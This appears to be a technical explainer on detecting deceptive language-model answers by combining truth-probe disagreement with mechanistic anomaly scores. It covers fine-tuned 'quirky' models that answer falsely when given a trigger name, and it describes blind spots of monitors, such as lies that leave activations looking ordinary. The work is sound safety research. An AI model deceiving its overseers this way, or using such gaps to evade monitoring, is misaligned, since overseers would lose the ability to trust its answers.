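# Detectors that combine truth-probe disagreement with mechanistic anomaly scores

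## Truth probes, their disagreement, and anomaly scores

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and outputs a score for whether a statement is true. A mechanistic anomaly detector also uses the model's internals, but it flags outputs that the model produces for different reasons than it does on examples people already trust. Both tools are meant for cases where a model may have information that its overseers lack, so its answers alone are poor evidence. Each tool fails in known ways, and several research groups have built detectors that combine the two or nearly do.

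### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem that both tools address. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. Part of the system, the predictor, takes in the camera's view so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to them. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some of these replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video still shows a diamond.

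To forecast a doctored video accurately, the predictor almost certainly has to represent the doctoring somewhere in its computation. That information is the "latent knowledge", and the problem is how to extract it. The natural first attempt is to train a reporter, an extra component that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple scenarios where they know the correct answers, then hope that it also answers truthfully in hard ones.

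Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training cannot distinguish. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal representation of the scene into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from watching the video. As long as people understand the scenario and make no mistakes, the two give identical answers, so they have the same training loss. If the diamond is stolen in a way that nobody could spot from the video, the translator answers that it is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there.

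Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem doesn't rule out strategies that usually work, or methods that examine the model's internals, as truth probes and anomaly detectors do.

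### What a truth probe computes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). These numbers are the activations, typically a few thousand per token per layer. Write $h(x)$ for the activations at one layer once the model has read statement $x$. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

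$$s(x) = w^\top h(x) + b$$

The score $s$ is the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe assigns to "true". A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, 2 means about 88%, and −2 means about 12%. Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts only $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $\log(1 + e^{-y\,s(x)})$ over the labelled examples, where $y$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one.

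The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) follow this recipe with the sign reversed, so that a high score indicates falsehood. Separate probes at six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, give six scores for every transcript. Running ten probes takes little more compute than running one, because probes reuse activations that the model computes anyway. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) gives this as the main appeal of probes in deployed systems.

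### Why several probes fit the trusted data

Training a truth probe requires a trusted set of examples, usually easy ones, on which people can confirm that the labels are right and that the model behaves normally. On this set the model tells the truth, so "this is true" and "this is what the model will say" give the same labels. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that training on such examples could equally be a search for either one. This is a smaller version of the choice between translator and simulator.

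In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that defines the ambiguity precisely. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to a speaker who claims to be an ally, and report its opposite to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer always match on ally trials and always differ on rival trials, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be reading either.

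Jayabahu grades the probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which most work in this area uses. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. If three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a fully reversed one gives 0.

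Jayabahu compared two probes on a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, that was prompted to deceive rivals. The first probe was trained on ally trials under that same prompt, and the second on ally trials under a different prompt. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit and the second 0.986. Testing on ally trials could not have revealed which probe would fail on rival trials. This is a toy game, and the better probe may only be reading a stored copy of the prompt, which states the bit outright, but the argument about labels does not depend on that.

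A probe may track something other than truth or what the model will say. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight linear probes from earlier work on three datasets in which truth conflicts with a property that usually accompanies it. In the first, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, but the right answer appears in round brackets, so it breaks the instruction while a wrong answer follows it. The second sets truth against how likely the model finds an answer, and the third sets it against the beliefs of a persona the model is playing. Each probe failed at least one of the three tests.

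The surplus also has a geometric reason. Jayabahu's ally-only probes had about 350 training examples and a few thousand weights. With more weights than examples, many directions can separate the true statements from the false ones perfectly. Training will settle on one of them, but that is no evidence that the chosen direction tracks truth.

Labelled examples of deception would help. When Jayabahu added rival trials with correct labels, the resulting probes ranked held-out rival trials perfectly in most configurations. However, no such labels exist for a model that has not yet been caught lying. A monitor can instead keep several candidate truth features, meaning probes or directions that all fit the trusted labels, and watch for inputs on which they disagree.

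### Measuring probe disagreement

Probe disagreement is a number for how far the candidates' answers differ on one input. The two simplest versions are the variance of the log-odds and a split vote, where each probe votes "true" if its log-odds are positive. They can come apart, as four invented inputs show:

| Input | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 | Variance | Vote (true–false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
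| A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 3–0 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.5 | −3.0 | 6.17 | 2–1 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2–1 |
| D | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.06 | 3–0 |

For input B the mean is 0.5, the squared deviations are 2.25, 4 and 12.25, and their average is 6.17. Both measures correctly flag B, because two probes assign a fairly high probability to "true" and the third assigns an even higher one to "false". On input C the vote splits only because all three probabilities are near 50%. On input D all three probes vote "true" and differ only in the probability they assign, yet the variance is almost as high as for B. Variance also requires the probes to share a scale. Some linear methods output a raw projection instead of log-odds, and without rescaling, the probe with the largest numbers would dominate the variance.

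The choice of candidate probes matters at least as much as the formula. Three near-copies of one probe will agree everywhere, including where they are all wrong. According to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on different tasks mostly point in nearly perpendicular directions, so a careless collection of them could disagree all the time on innocent inputs. Useful candidates agree on normal inputs, including hard ones, and disagree when something has gone wrong, but nothing in the trusted set guarantees this behavior.

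### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The other warning signal concerns how a model produced its output, not whether the output is true. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a version of the task in which a defender has a trained model and a trusted set on which the model behaves normally. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the model's output came from the mechanisms at work on the trusted set or from some other mechanism. An image classifier might output "airplane" because the picture shows wings and a fuselage, or because an attacker trained it to respond that way to a small checkerboard pattern (a backdoor). The output is the same in both cases, and it is correct in both if the checkerboard appears on a photo of an airplane.

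Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains that a model can handle an ordinary input abnormally and a strange input normally. A sum with larger numbers than any in the trusted set is an unusual input, but there is no mechanistic anomaly if the model adds them by its usual method. Conversely, when a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, the model may lack the answer, or it may have the answer and portray the character as ignorant, and the story could be word for word the same in both cases.

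In practice, detectors blur this distinction. Erik Jenner notes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that the field has no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. Working detectors therefore compute a stand-in, an anomaly score for how unusual the input's internal features are relative to the trusted set, and a strange input alone can raise that score. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) encountered this problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. In an earlier version of their task, every normal prompt carried the name "Alice", so a detector could do well just by registering a different name. When they spread the prompts over 32 names, detection got worse or no better on every dataset but one.

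### The Mahalanobis distance

The most common anomaly score here is the Mahalanobis distance. It is the distance from the average trusted example, scaled by how much the trusted examples vary, and vary together, in each direction. Let $x$ be the feature vector of a new input, $\mu$ the mean of the trusted feature vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. Then

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

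Suppose there are only two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on the trusted set, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second point scores much higher because the two features usually rise and fall together, and (2, −2) breaks that pattern, while (2, 2) follows it with somewhat large values.

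If the two numbers are the log-odds of two truth probes, the point (2, −2) is a case of probe disagreement, and the Mahalanobis distance detects it without a separate formula for disagreement. But the distance also grows when both log-odds are unusually extreme in the same direction. At (9, 9), where the probes agree completely, it is about 9.2, slightly more than at (2, −2).

More often the features are the activations themselves, which makes $\Sigma$ large. For a layer with 4,096 activations, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer trusted examples than activations, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and researchers must simplify the calculation. Johnston and colleagues, for instance, also tried measuring distance only along the few directions in which the trusted data vary most.

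AUROC also applies to anomaly scores, where it is the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. It lets researchers compare methods without choosing a threshold, but any real monitor needs one. Mallen and colleagues warn that the threshold may be hard to set when the trusted examples are all easy, since the detector should not flag hard questions that the model answers honestly.

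### Three ways to join the signals

The designs differ in where the two signals meet.

- Disagreement as an input to the anomaly score. The detector collects the log-odds of several probes into a feature vector and computes the Mahalanobis distance of that vector from the trusted ones. Mallen and colleagues did this with one probe per layer.
- Anomaly detection on the probes' own workings. Here the features record how a probe arrives at its output. Johnston and colleagues estimated how much interventions at earlier points in the network would change a probe's output, and looked for unusual patterns of such changes. They call these features "probe shift".
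- A rule applied to two separate alarms. One detector measures disagreement, another measures anomaly, each has its own threshold, and the system flags an input if both fire (or, more cautiously, if either does).

In the last design, suppose each alarm catches 80% of anomalous inputs and wrongly fires on 5% of normal ones, and that one input in a thousand is anomalous. Either alarm alone then gives about 50 false alarms and 0.8 real catches per thousand inputs. Suppose also that the alarms are conditionally independent, meaning that among normal inputs, and separately among anomalous ones, knowing one alarm's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. Requiring both alarms to fire then cuts the false alarms to about 2.5 per thousand and still catches 64% of anomalies. Flagging an input when either fires catches 96%, but with nearly twice the false alarms of a single alarm. If instead the two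 alarms always fire together, both rules perform exactly like a single alarm, so the second detector adds nothing.

So a second detector can be useful without being better than the first. Mallen and colleagues similarly argue that a method for eliciting latent knowledge can still be useful when it is no more accurate than existing sources of information, if its errors are decorrelated from theirs. Probe disagreement and anomaly scores might make different errors, since the first concerns the content of an answer and the second concerns how the model produced it. But both usually read the same activations and learn what is normal from the same easy examples, so an honest answer to a hard question might well set off both, and a lie that leaves the activations looking ordinary might set off neither. It is therefore an open question whether their errors differ enough to make the combination worth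 building.

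## An anomaly score computed from probe outputs

In a paper first released in December 2023, Mallen and colleagues introduced an anomaly score computed from probe outputs. The score was meant to flag inputs that the model answers using a faulty rule. Some algebra shows how much of the score measures disagreement between the probes.

### Quirky models

Testing such a detector requires a model that sometimes gives wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly, and a record of when it does so. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned such models using prompts that each contain a character's name. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name is Alice and to give the answer produced by a fixed faulty rule when the name is Bob. Each model has to handle both characters, so it can't lose the ability to answer correctly.

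The 12 datasets contain questions with two possible answers. Five cover arithmetic (addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring). The others cover capital cities, the hemispheres cities are in, city populations, authors, the sentiment of a text, whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI), and school science (SciQ).

Each dataset has its own faulty rule. In the addition set, Bob's rule is normal addition with one digit of the total raised by 1. Suppose the true total is 43. If the prompt proposes 43, the model should answer "true" for Alice and "false" for Bob. If it proposes 90, which is wrong by either method, the model should answer "false" for both. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, stresses in a later account that Bob's answers always come from the same unreliable method, even though some are correct. For a mechanistic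 anomaly detector, every prompt with Bob's name is therefore an anomaly, including those where the faulty rule gives the right answer.

Johnston and colleagues later fine-tuned other models on modified versions of these datasets, and often saw training proceed in two stages. The models first learned to answer correctly, then learned to answer differently for Bob. This order fits the idea that the faulty rule is added to an intact ability to answer correctly, although a training curve can't show how the finished model works inside.

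Erik Jenner groups quirky models with backdoor detection because a feature of the prompt triggers the unusual behaviour. In some of the backdoors that earlier detectors targeted, the trigger fixes the output regardless of the rest of the input. A quirky model still has to process the question when the prompt names Bob, so a detector can't rely on the answer being independent of the rest of the input.

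### Easy questions for training, hard ones for testing

Mallen and colleagues also gave every question a difficulty score; in the population set, for instance, questions about smaller cities count as harder. They trained the probes and the detector only on easy questions with Alice's name, the trusted set, and tested them on hard questions. Johnston and colleagues took trusted examples from the easiest quarter of each dataset and test examples from the hardest quarter.

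Anomalies are harder to detect when the normal test examples also differ from the trusted ones. EleutherAI plotted the activations from halfway through a model fine-tuned on the population questions. Bob's prompts separated clearly from Alice's along the direction of greatest variation, and Alice's hard questions separated from her easy ones along the next direction. A good detector would respond only to the first difference, but an example's distance from the average easy example grows with both.

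The probes generalized fairly well across the change of character and difficulty. Mallen and colleagues measured how well a model's own answers ranked true statements above false ones for Alice and for Bob, and then how much of the gap between the two a probe could close. For example, if the answers had an AUROC of 0.95 for Alice and 0.45 for Bob, a probe with an AUROC of 0.895 on Bob's prompts would recover 89% of the gap. Their best method was a logistic regression on contrast pairs, which compares the activations for the same question with each of its two answers. It did recover 89% of the gap, and 75% on questions harder than those used for training.

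### From probe outputs to a score

The anomaly detector needs no examples of Bob's behaviour. It works in five steps:

1. Run the model on Alice's easy questions and record the activations at each layer.
2. Train one probe per layer on those activations.
3. For each easy question, join the probes' log-odds into a vector with one entry per layer.
4. Fit a Gaussian, the multi-dimensional version of the bell curve, to these vectors by computing their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
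5. For a new question, compute the same kind of vector and its Mahalanobis distance from $\mu$.

Mahalanobis distance is used because it ranks inputs by how improbable they are under the Gaussian. The Gaussian's log-density at a point is a constant minus half the squared distance, so a larger distance means a lower density.

EleutherAI describes the target in step 2 as the model's own output. On Alice's easy questions, the output is almost always the correct answer, so the labels would hardly change if the target were the truth. As in the ally-and-rival game, the labels are therefore ambiguous, and probes at different layers can learn to predict different targets.

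The vectors are also short. Mistral 7B, for example, has 32 layers, so $\Sigma$ has only 528 distinct entries, compared with millions for a layer's raw activations. A few hundred trusted questions can be enough to estimate and invert it. But anything the probes don't detect can't affect the score.

### Agreement and disagreement inside the distance

Two probes are enough to see what the distance measures. Let $a$ and $b$ be their log-odds on a new input, shifted and rescaled so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 on the trusted set, and let $r$ be their correlation there. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

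$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & r \\ r & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{1-r^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -r \\ -r & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the squared distance is

$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2rab + b^2}{1-r^2}$$

Now rewrite this in terms of the sum $a+b$ and the difference $a-b$. Since $a^2+b^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}[(a+b)^2+(a-b)^2]$ and $ab = \tfrac{1}{4}[(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2]$, the expression splits into two terms:

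$$D^2 = \frac{(a+b)^2}{2(1+r)} + \frac{(a-b)^2}{2(1-r)}$$

The first term grows when both probes move away from their usual values in the same direction. The second grows when they move apart, and it equals the variance of the two outputs multiplied by $2/(1-r)$. Disagreement therefore gets more weight the more closely the probes agreed on trusted data. If the probes were uncorrelated, the two terms would have equal weights. At $r = 0.9$, the squared difference counts 19 times as much as the squared sum.

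The table applies the formula to five invented inputs with $r = 0.9$.

| Outputs | Sum term | Difference term | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.21 | 0 | 2.05 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 5 | 2.24 |
| (3, 1) | 4.21 | 20 | 4.92 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 80 | 8.94 |
| (10, 10) | 105.26 | 0 | 10.3 |

The distances for (2, 2) and (2, −2) differ because the first comes entirely from the sum term and the second entirely from the heavily weighted difference term. A mild disagreement around the usual values, at (0.5, −0.5), has a very low score. The extreme agreement at (10, 10) has the highest score in the table. That could be useful if the model processes anomalous inputs in a way that makes every probe unusually confident. It could equally be a false alarm on an odd but honest question.

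With more probes, disagreement counts for even more. Suppose there are $n$ probes, again with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has correlation $r$. If $\bar{s}$ is the average of their outputs on a new input and $V$ is the variance of those outputs, then

$$D^2 = \frac{n\,\bar{s}^2}{1+(n-1)r} + \frac{n\,V}{1-r}$$

For 32 probes and $r = 0.9$, the squared average has a weight of about 1.1 and the variance a weight of 320. If all 32 outputs are 10, the distance is about 10.5. If 31 are 2 and the other is −2, it is about 12.6. A single layer whose output differs from the rest can thus produce a larger distance than extreme outputs that all agree. This is useful if that layer has detected something, but harmful if its probe is just unreliable on hard questions.

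Each layer of a transformer adds to the activations it receives, so neighbouring layers are usually more correlated than distant ones. A given difference between two neighbours therefore typically adds more to the distance than the same difference between an early and a late layer.

### How well the score detected Bob

The AUROC for telling Bob's prompts from Alice's averaged between 0.90 and 0.95 across the datasets, depending on the type of probe. It was close to 1 on most of the arithmetic sets. SciQ was harder, and supervised probes that read a single prompt rather than a contrast pair reached only about 0.83 there. EleutherAI adds that the average was close to 0.99 on the datasets where the models had learned strongly quirky behaviour. Some of the weaker results may therefore come from models that barely changed their behaviour for Bob.

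These are good results for a detector that has never seen an example of the faulty rule. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs would catch half of the anomalies at an AUROC of 0.95, but only about one in six at 0.83.

### Why the layers might disagree

Mallen and colleagues' probe results suggest why the score works. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers tended to keep tracking the truth, while probes in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. For a true statement that Bob's rule rejects, a middle-layer probe would give positive log-odds and a later one might give negative log-odds. On Alice's easy questions, truth and output coincide, so the two probes' log-odds rise and fall together and are highly correlated in the fitted Gaussian. Opposite signs on Bob's prompt break that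 correlation, which sharply increases the distance.

This explanation is an interpretation, because the detection results give one total score per input and don't separate the part due to disagreement from the part due to extreme agreement.

Some evidence from EleutherAI's later work supports this. The team paired prompts that differed only in whether they used an Alice-type or Bob-type name, then estimated how much the answer would change if activations from one prompt replaced those from the other along a single connection in the network. In Mistral 7B, a connection between the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers appeared to play a large part in switching the answer on several datasets. If much of the switch happens that late, earlier layers could well carry the correct answer even when the model gives Bob's. EleutherAI also suggests that the model might compute both answers and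 choose between them at the end.

Other evidence suggests that the anomaly score may reflect the Bob context rather than a split between truth and output. EleutherAI tested a detector that applies the Mahalanobis distance directly to activations. Its AUROC was 0.866 on questions where the two characters' answers agree and 0.856 where they differ. If the detector relied only on a split between truth and output, it should have done badly where the answers agree, because Bob's rule then gives the right answer. It was evidently responding to the Bob context and not to false answers as such. This is a success for mechanistic anomaly detection, because the model is using the faulty rule in both cases. But activations contain far more information than the log-odds of a few dozen probes, so the result doesn't settle what happens when the features are probe outputs. Running the same comparison on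 probe outputs, with the sum and difference terms scored separately, would test this much more directly.

### Probes that differ mainly by layer

The probes in Mallen and colleagues' detector share the same training questions, labels and training method, and differ mainly in the layer they read. The detector wasn't designed to find rival candidate truth features, such as one that tracks the truth and another that tracks the model's output. It has no step that searches for alternative features and discards those that fail on trusted data. If some probes do track truth and others output, that is a lucky result of how the model's computation is organized.

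The detector could therefore miss a false answer if all the probes track the output and agree on the false answer, or if they all track the truth and agree on the correct answer while the model gives a different one. In the second case, better truth probes would make the detector worse, because the vector has no entry for the model's own answer. Adding that answer as a feature, or just comparing it with a probe, would expose the lie in the second case but not in the first.

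An unbalanced trusted set can also distort the score. In the version of SciQ that Johnston and colleagues used, over 99% of the easy questions were labeled "true" and over 99% of the hard test questions were labeled "false". Suppose that two probes have an average log-odds of 3 on such easy questions, again with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An honest and correct "false" at (−3, −3) is then 6.2 from the mean. A real disagreement at (3, 1), where one probe gives its usual output and the other is 2 lower, is only 4.6 from the mean. The detector would rank the honest answer as more suspicious than the disagreement, only because the trusted set contained almost no false statements.

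It's unclear how much this explains the weak result on SciQ in the original paper, since EleutherAI used an alternate version of that dataset. Detection can also work despite label imbalance. The population set had an equally extreme reversal between Alice's easy and hard questions, yet detectors for Mistral 7B had an average AUROC of 0.909 on it. AUROC compares hard normal questions with hard anomalous ones, so it can stay high if the reversal raises both groups' scores by similar amounts. But a threshold set on the easy questions would still produce many false alarms.

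### The names gave the anomaly away

The most serious weakness was that the test used the fixed names "Alice" and "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score without picking up anything about how the model reached its answer. A real trigger for bad behaviour is likely to be far subtler than a name that never appears in the trusted data.

A detector that sees only probe outputs may still have this problem. EleutherAI reasoned that a good probe for the answer ought to ignore the character's name, but nothing in the training data forces it to. When every training prompt contains "Alice", any effect of the name on a probe's output is the same for all of them, and the probe's constant term can absorb it. On a prompt with "Bob", the effect may change. If $\delta_l$ is the resulting change in the activations at layer $l$, and $w_l$ holds that probe's weights, then the log-odds shift by $w_l^\top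 \delta_l$. This shift can be positive at one layer and negative at another, so it would affect the Mahalanobis distance in the same way as disagreement about the truth.

To remove the cue, the team prepared 16 names for characters who behave like Alice and 16 for those who behave like Bob. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-type names, and the test prompts used the other 12 along with 12 of the Bob-type names. Every name in the test was therefore new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated an anomaly. EleutherAI then found that the original method, with its probes at each layer, performed significantly worse. Johnston and colleagues had measured the decline on most datasets using raw activations, so the fixed names had apparently helped detection with both probe outputs and raw activations.

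The size of the drop doesn't precisely measure how much the original detector relied on the name, because the change also required new fine-tuning, and the resulting models weren't always as quirky. On the capitals and authors sets, the models began to overfit before they had learned to behave very differently for Bob-type names, and EleutherAI left both sets out of its analysis. A weaker difference in behaviour could also explain part of the decline on other datasets. Even so, an original AUROC of 0.95 doesn't show that the detector had learned to recognise a faulty way of answering.

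Varied names don't remove every shortcut. During fine-tuning the model must learn which names call for the faulty rule, so it probably represents them as a group, and a detector can respond to that representation. This is less of a flaw than spotting the word "Bob", because the grouping is part of how the model comes to use the rule. But the detector's success then depends on how clearly the model separates the two contexts. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, the distance between the average activations for the two types of name, relative to the overall spread of the activations, explained the activation-based detector's performance very well, and Llama 3.1 8B, where the separation was smaller, was much harder to monitor outside arithmetic.

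After the drop, EleutherAI tried other features to improve accuracy. Among detectors that learned only from trusted examples, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations did best, with an average AUROC of 0.87. Results varied widely by dataset, with an AUROC of at least 0.988 on seven of the ten remaining datasets but only 0.57 on NLI. The team also kept the probes but recorded how interventions inside the network would change each probe's answer, rather than the answer itself.

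## Anomaly detection on how a probe reaches its answer

A detector that records how interventions would change a probe's output can give different anomaly scores to two inputs with the same output if the probe reached that output in different ways. EleutherAI estimated the interventions' effects on the output with attribution patching.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching tests whether a component of a network matters for an answer by replacing its activation with another value, running the rest of the network and seeing how the output changes. Testing many components this way is slow because each replacement needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

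Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, avoids most of these runs by using gradients. Let $a$ be a component's activation, $a'$ its replacement and $M$ the model's output. The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in $a$, so the estimated effect of the replacement is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a'-a)^\top \nabla_a M$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every component at once.

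For example, suppose the activation is (1, 2), the replacement is (0, 1), and the output is $3a_1 + a_2^2$. The output falls from 7 to 1, an effect of −6. The gradient at (1, 2) is (3, 4), so attribution patching estimates (−1)(3) + (−1)(4) = −7. The estimate is exact for $a_1$, because the output is linear in $a_1$. It is off by 1 for $a_2$, because the curve flattens as $a_2$ falls and the estimate uses only the slope at the starting point.

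In Nanda's version, the replacement comes from a second prompt that differs from the first in one key detail. A detector trained only on Alice's prompts has no such paired prompt, so EleutherAI instead replaced the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) with that head's mean output. If the mean comes from trusted prompts, the output of a head that carries the character's type will already be close to the mean on an Alice prompt, so replacing it will have little effect there but could have a large effect on a Bob prompt.

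Attention heads are a sensible choice for this approximation. Nanda found that it works decently for small activations, such as head outputs, but badly for the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to.

### Two descriptions of probe shift

EleutherAI estimates the effect of each replacement on the model's output, measured as the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No". It also estimates the effect on a probe that it trained at a later layer to predict that output. In its first research update, EleutherAI defines probe shift as the difference between these two effects. A probe at layer $i$ has one probe shift for every head in the layers before it, or roughly 900 for a probe at layer 28 of Mistral 7B.

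The invented numbers below show how this could expose Bob's rule. Head A carries information about the correct answer, and head B carries the character's type.

| Prompt | Head replaced | Effect on output | Effect on probe | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | A | −2.0 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Alice | B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Bob | A | −0.3 | −1.9 | 1.6 |
| Bob | B | −2.4 | −0.2 | −2.2 |

On Alice's prompt, the output and the probe both depend on head A. On Bob's prompt, the probe still depends on head A, but the output depends mostly on head B. An anomaly score fitted to the small shifts on Alice's prompt would flag the large shifts on Bob's.

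Johnston and colleagues describe probe shift differently, as an estimate of how much interventions can reduce the accuracy of a probe that predicts the model's outputs on trusted data. Neither their description nor EleutherAI's is a formula, and the two may not mean the same thing. If the intervention also changes the output that the probe has to predict, the probe loses accuracy when the intervention affects the probe and the model's output differently, which is close to EleutherAI's definition. If the target stays fixed at the original output, the feature measures only the probe's sensitivity to the intervention and doesn't compare it with the model's.

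Both documents seem to have used the same features, since eight of the ten dataset scores for Mistral 7B with the Mahalanobis distance are identical to three decimal places. This doesn't show which description is accurate, and the interpretation below is based on EleutherAI's.

### The model as a second probe

Some algebra shows why this gap resembles probe disagreement. Let $h$ be the activations at the probe's layer, and let $\delta_k$ be the estimated change in $h$ when head $k$ gets its replacement value. The probe has fixed weights $w$, so its output changes by $w^\top \delta_k$. The model's output changes by about $g(x)^\top \delta_k$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $h$ on input $x$. Probe shift is then

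$$\big(g(x) - w\big)^\top \delta_k$$

In effect, $g(x)$ is a second probe that the model's later layers supply. Probe shift compares how strongly the two probes respond to the same change, whereas ordinary probe disagreement compares the answers that two probes give.

Training on trusted data makes $w$ and $g(x)$ respond similarly only to changes that occur in that data. The trusted data contains no changes in the character's type, and the model may respond strongly to such a change because its later layers have learned to use the name. The same ambiguity arises when two probes fit the trusted labels equally well, but here one of the two candidates is the model itself.

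The gap also grows when a head's output is far from its mean, because that makes $\delta_k$ large. An odd but honest question could therefore produce a large gap even if the model is using its activations in the usual way.

### Local outlier factor

EleutherAI scored these features with the Mahalanobis distance and with the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the trusted data are around a new point and around its neighbours. Let $N(p)$ be the $k$ trusted examples nearest to a point $p$, let $d(p,o)$ be the distance from $p$ to a neighbour $o$, and let $d_k(o)$ be the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The local density at $p$ is

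$$\rho(p) = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N(p)} \max\{d(p,o),\, d_k(o)\}\right]^{-1}$$

The local outlier factor of a point $p$ is the average of $\rho(o)/\rho(p)$ over its neighbours $o$. A value near 1 means $p$ lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and larger values mean $p$ is more isolated.

This helps when normal examples form separate groups. Suppose true and false statements form tight clusters at 3 and −3 on some feature. A new point at 0 is at the overall mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero. But it is about 3 away from the nearest trusted examples, and if those are typically 0.1 apart, its local outlier factor is about 30.

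### How well probe shift detected Bob

Johnston and colleagues tested probe shift on the quirky datasets with varied names. The table gives average AUROCs, with scores combined across layers. The method in the middle row leaves out the probe and uses attribution patching to estimate effects on the model's output.

| Features | Mistral 7B, local outlier factor | Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis | Llama 3.1 8B, local outlier factor | Llama 3.1 8B, Mahalanobis |
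|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe shift | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.737 | 0.652 |
| Effects on output | 0.850 | 0.827 | 0.730 | 0.639 |
| Raw activations | 0.846 | 0.816 | 0.762 | 0.741 |

Probe shift's apparent advantage over raw activations on Mistral and its apparent disadvantage on Llama are both less clear than they look. The Mistral average for probe shift includes the squaring dataset, but the average for raw activations does not. On the nine datasets they share, the order reverses with the local outlier factor, which gives 0.846 for raw activations and 0.838 for probe shift. The Mahalanobis score of 0.816 for raw activations is also well below the 0.871 in EleutherAI's earlier update. The earlier score would put raw activations ahead of probe shift.

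The Llama averages have the opposite problem because they include three datasets (SciQ, NLI and hemispheres) on which Llama never learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little for a detector to find. Without those three, the local outlier factor gives nearly equal results, 0.848 for probe shift and 0.843 for activations.

The probe itself contributed little. Probe shift beat effects on the output in all four columns, but only by 0.002 to 0.019. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of its attribution patching methods consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations. After the Llama results, EleutherAI made this line of work a lower priority.

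### Where probe shift helped

Probe shift did better than the other two methods on Llama's sentiment questions, though this doesn't show in the averages. With the local outlier factor, its AUROC was 0.741, against 0.659 for effects on the output and 0.488 for raw activations. Llama had clearly learned Bob's rule on this dataset, so the activation-based detector was missing real anomalies. EleutherAI took this as evidence that attribution patching can work where activation-based methods don't, but noted that this usually isn't the case.

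That result is weak evidence because the same dataset gave the opposite result on Mistral, where probe shift scored 0.409, worse than guessing, and raw activations scored 0.658. On Mistral's NLI questions, probe shift did much better than activations, at 0.887 against 0.513, but a detector using effects on the output reached 0.957 without any probe.

Probe shift was also particularly insensitive to the choice of layer, which is a more practical advantage. On Mistral's hemisphere questions, with the Mahalanobis distance, detectors at single layers had an average AUROC of 0.907 with probe shift and 0.821 with raw activations. Combining the layers raised these to 0.952 and 0.988. Raw activations therefore did better with the layers combined, but a monitor limited to one layer, chosen without any anomalies to test on, would probably have done better with probe shift.

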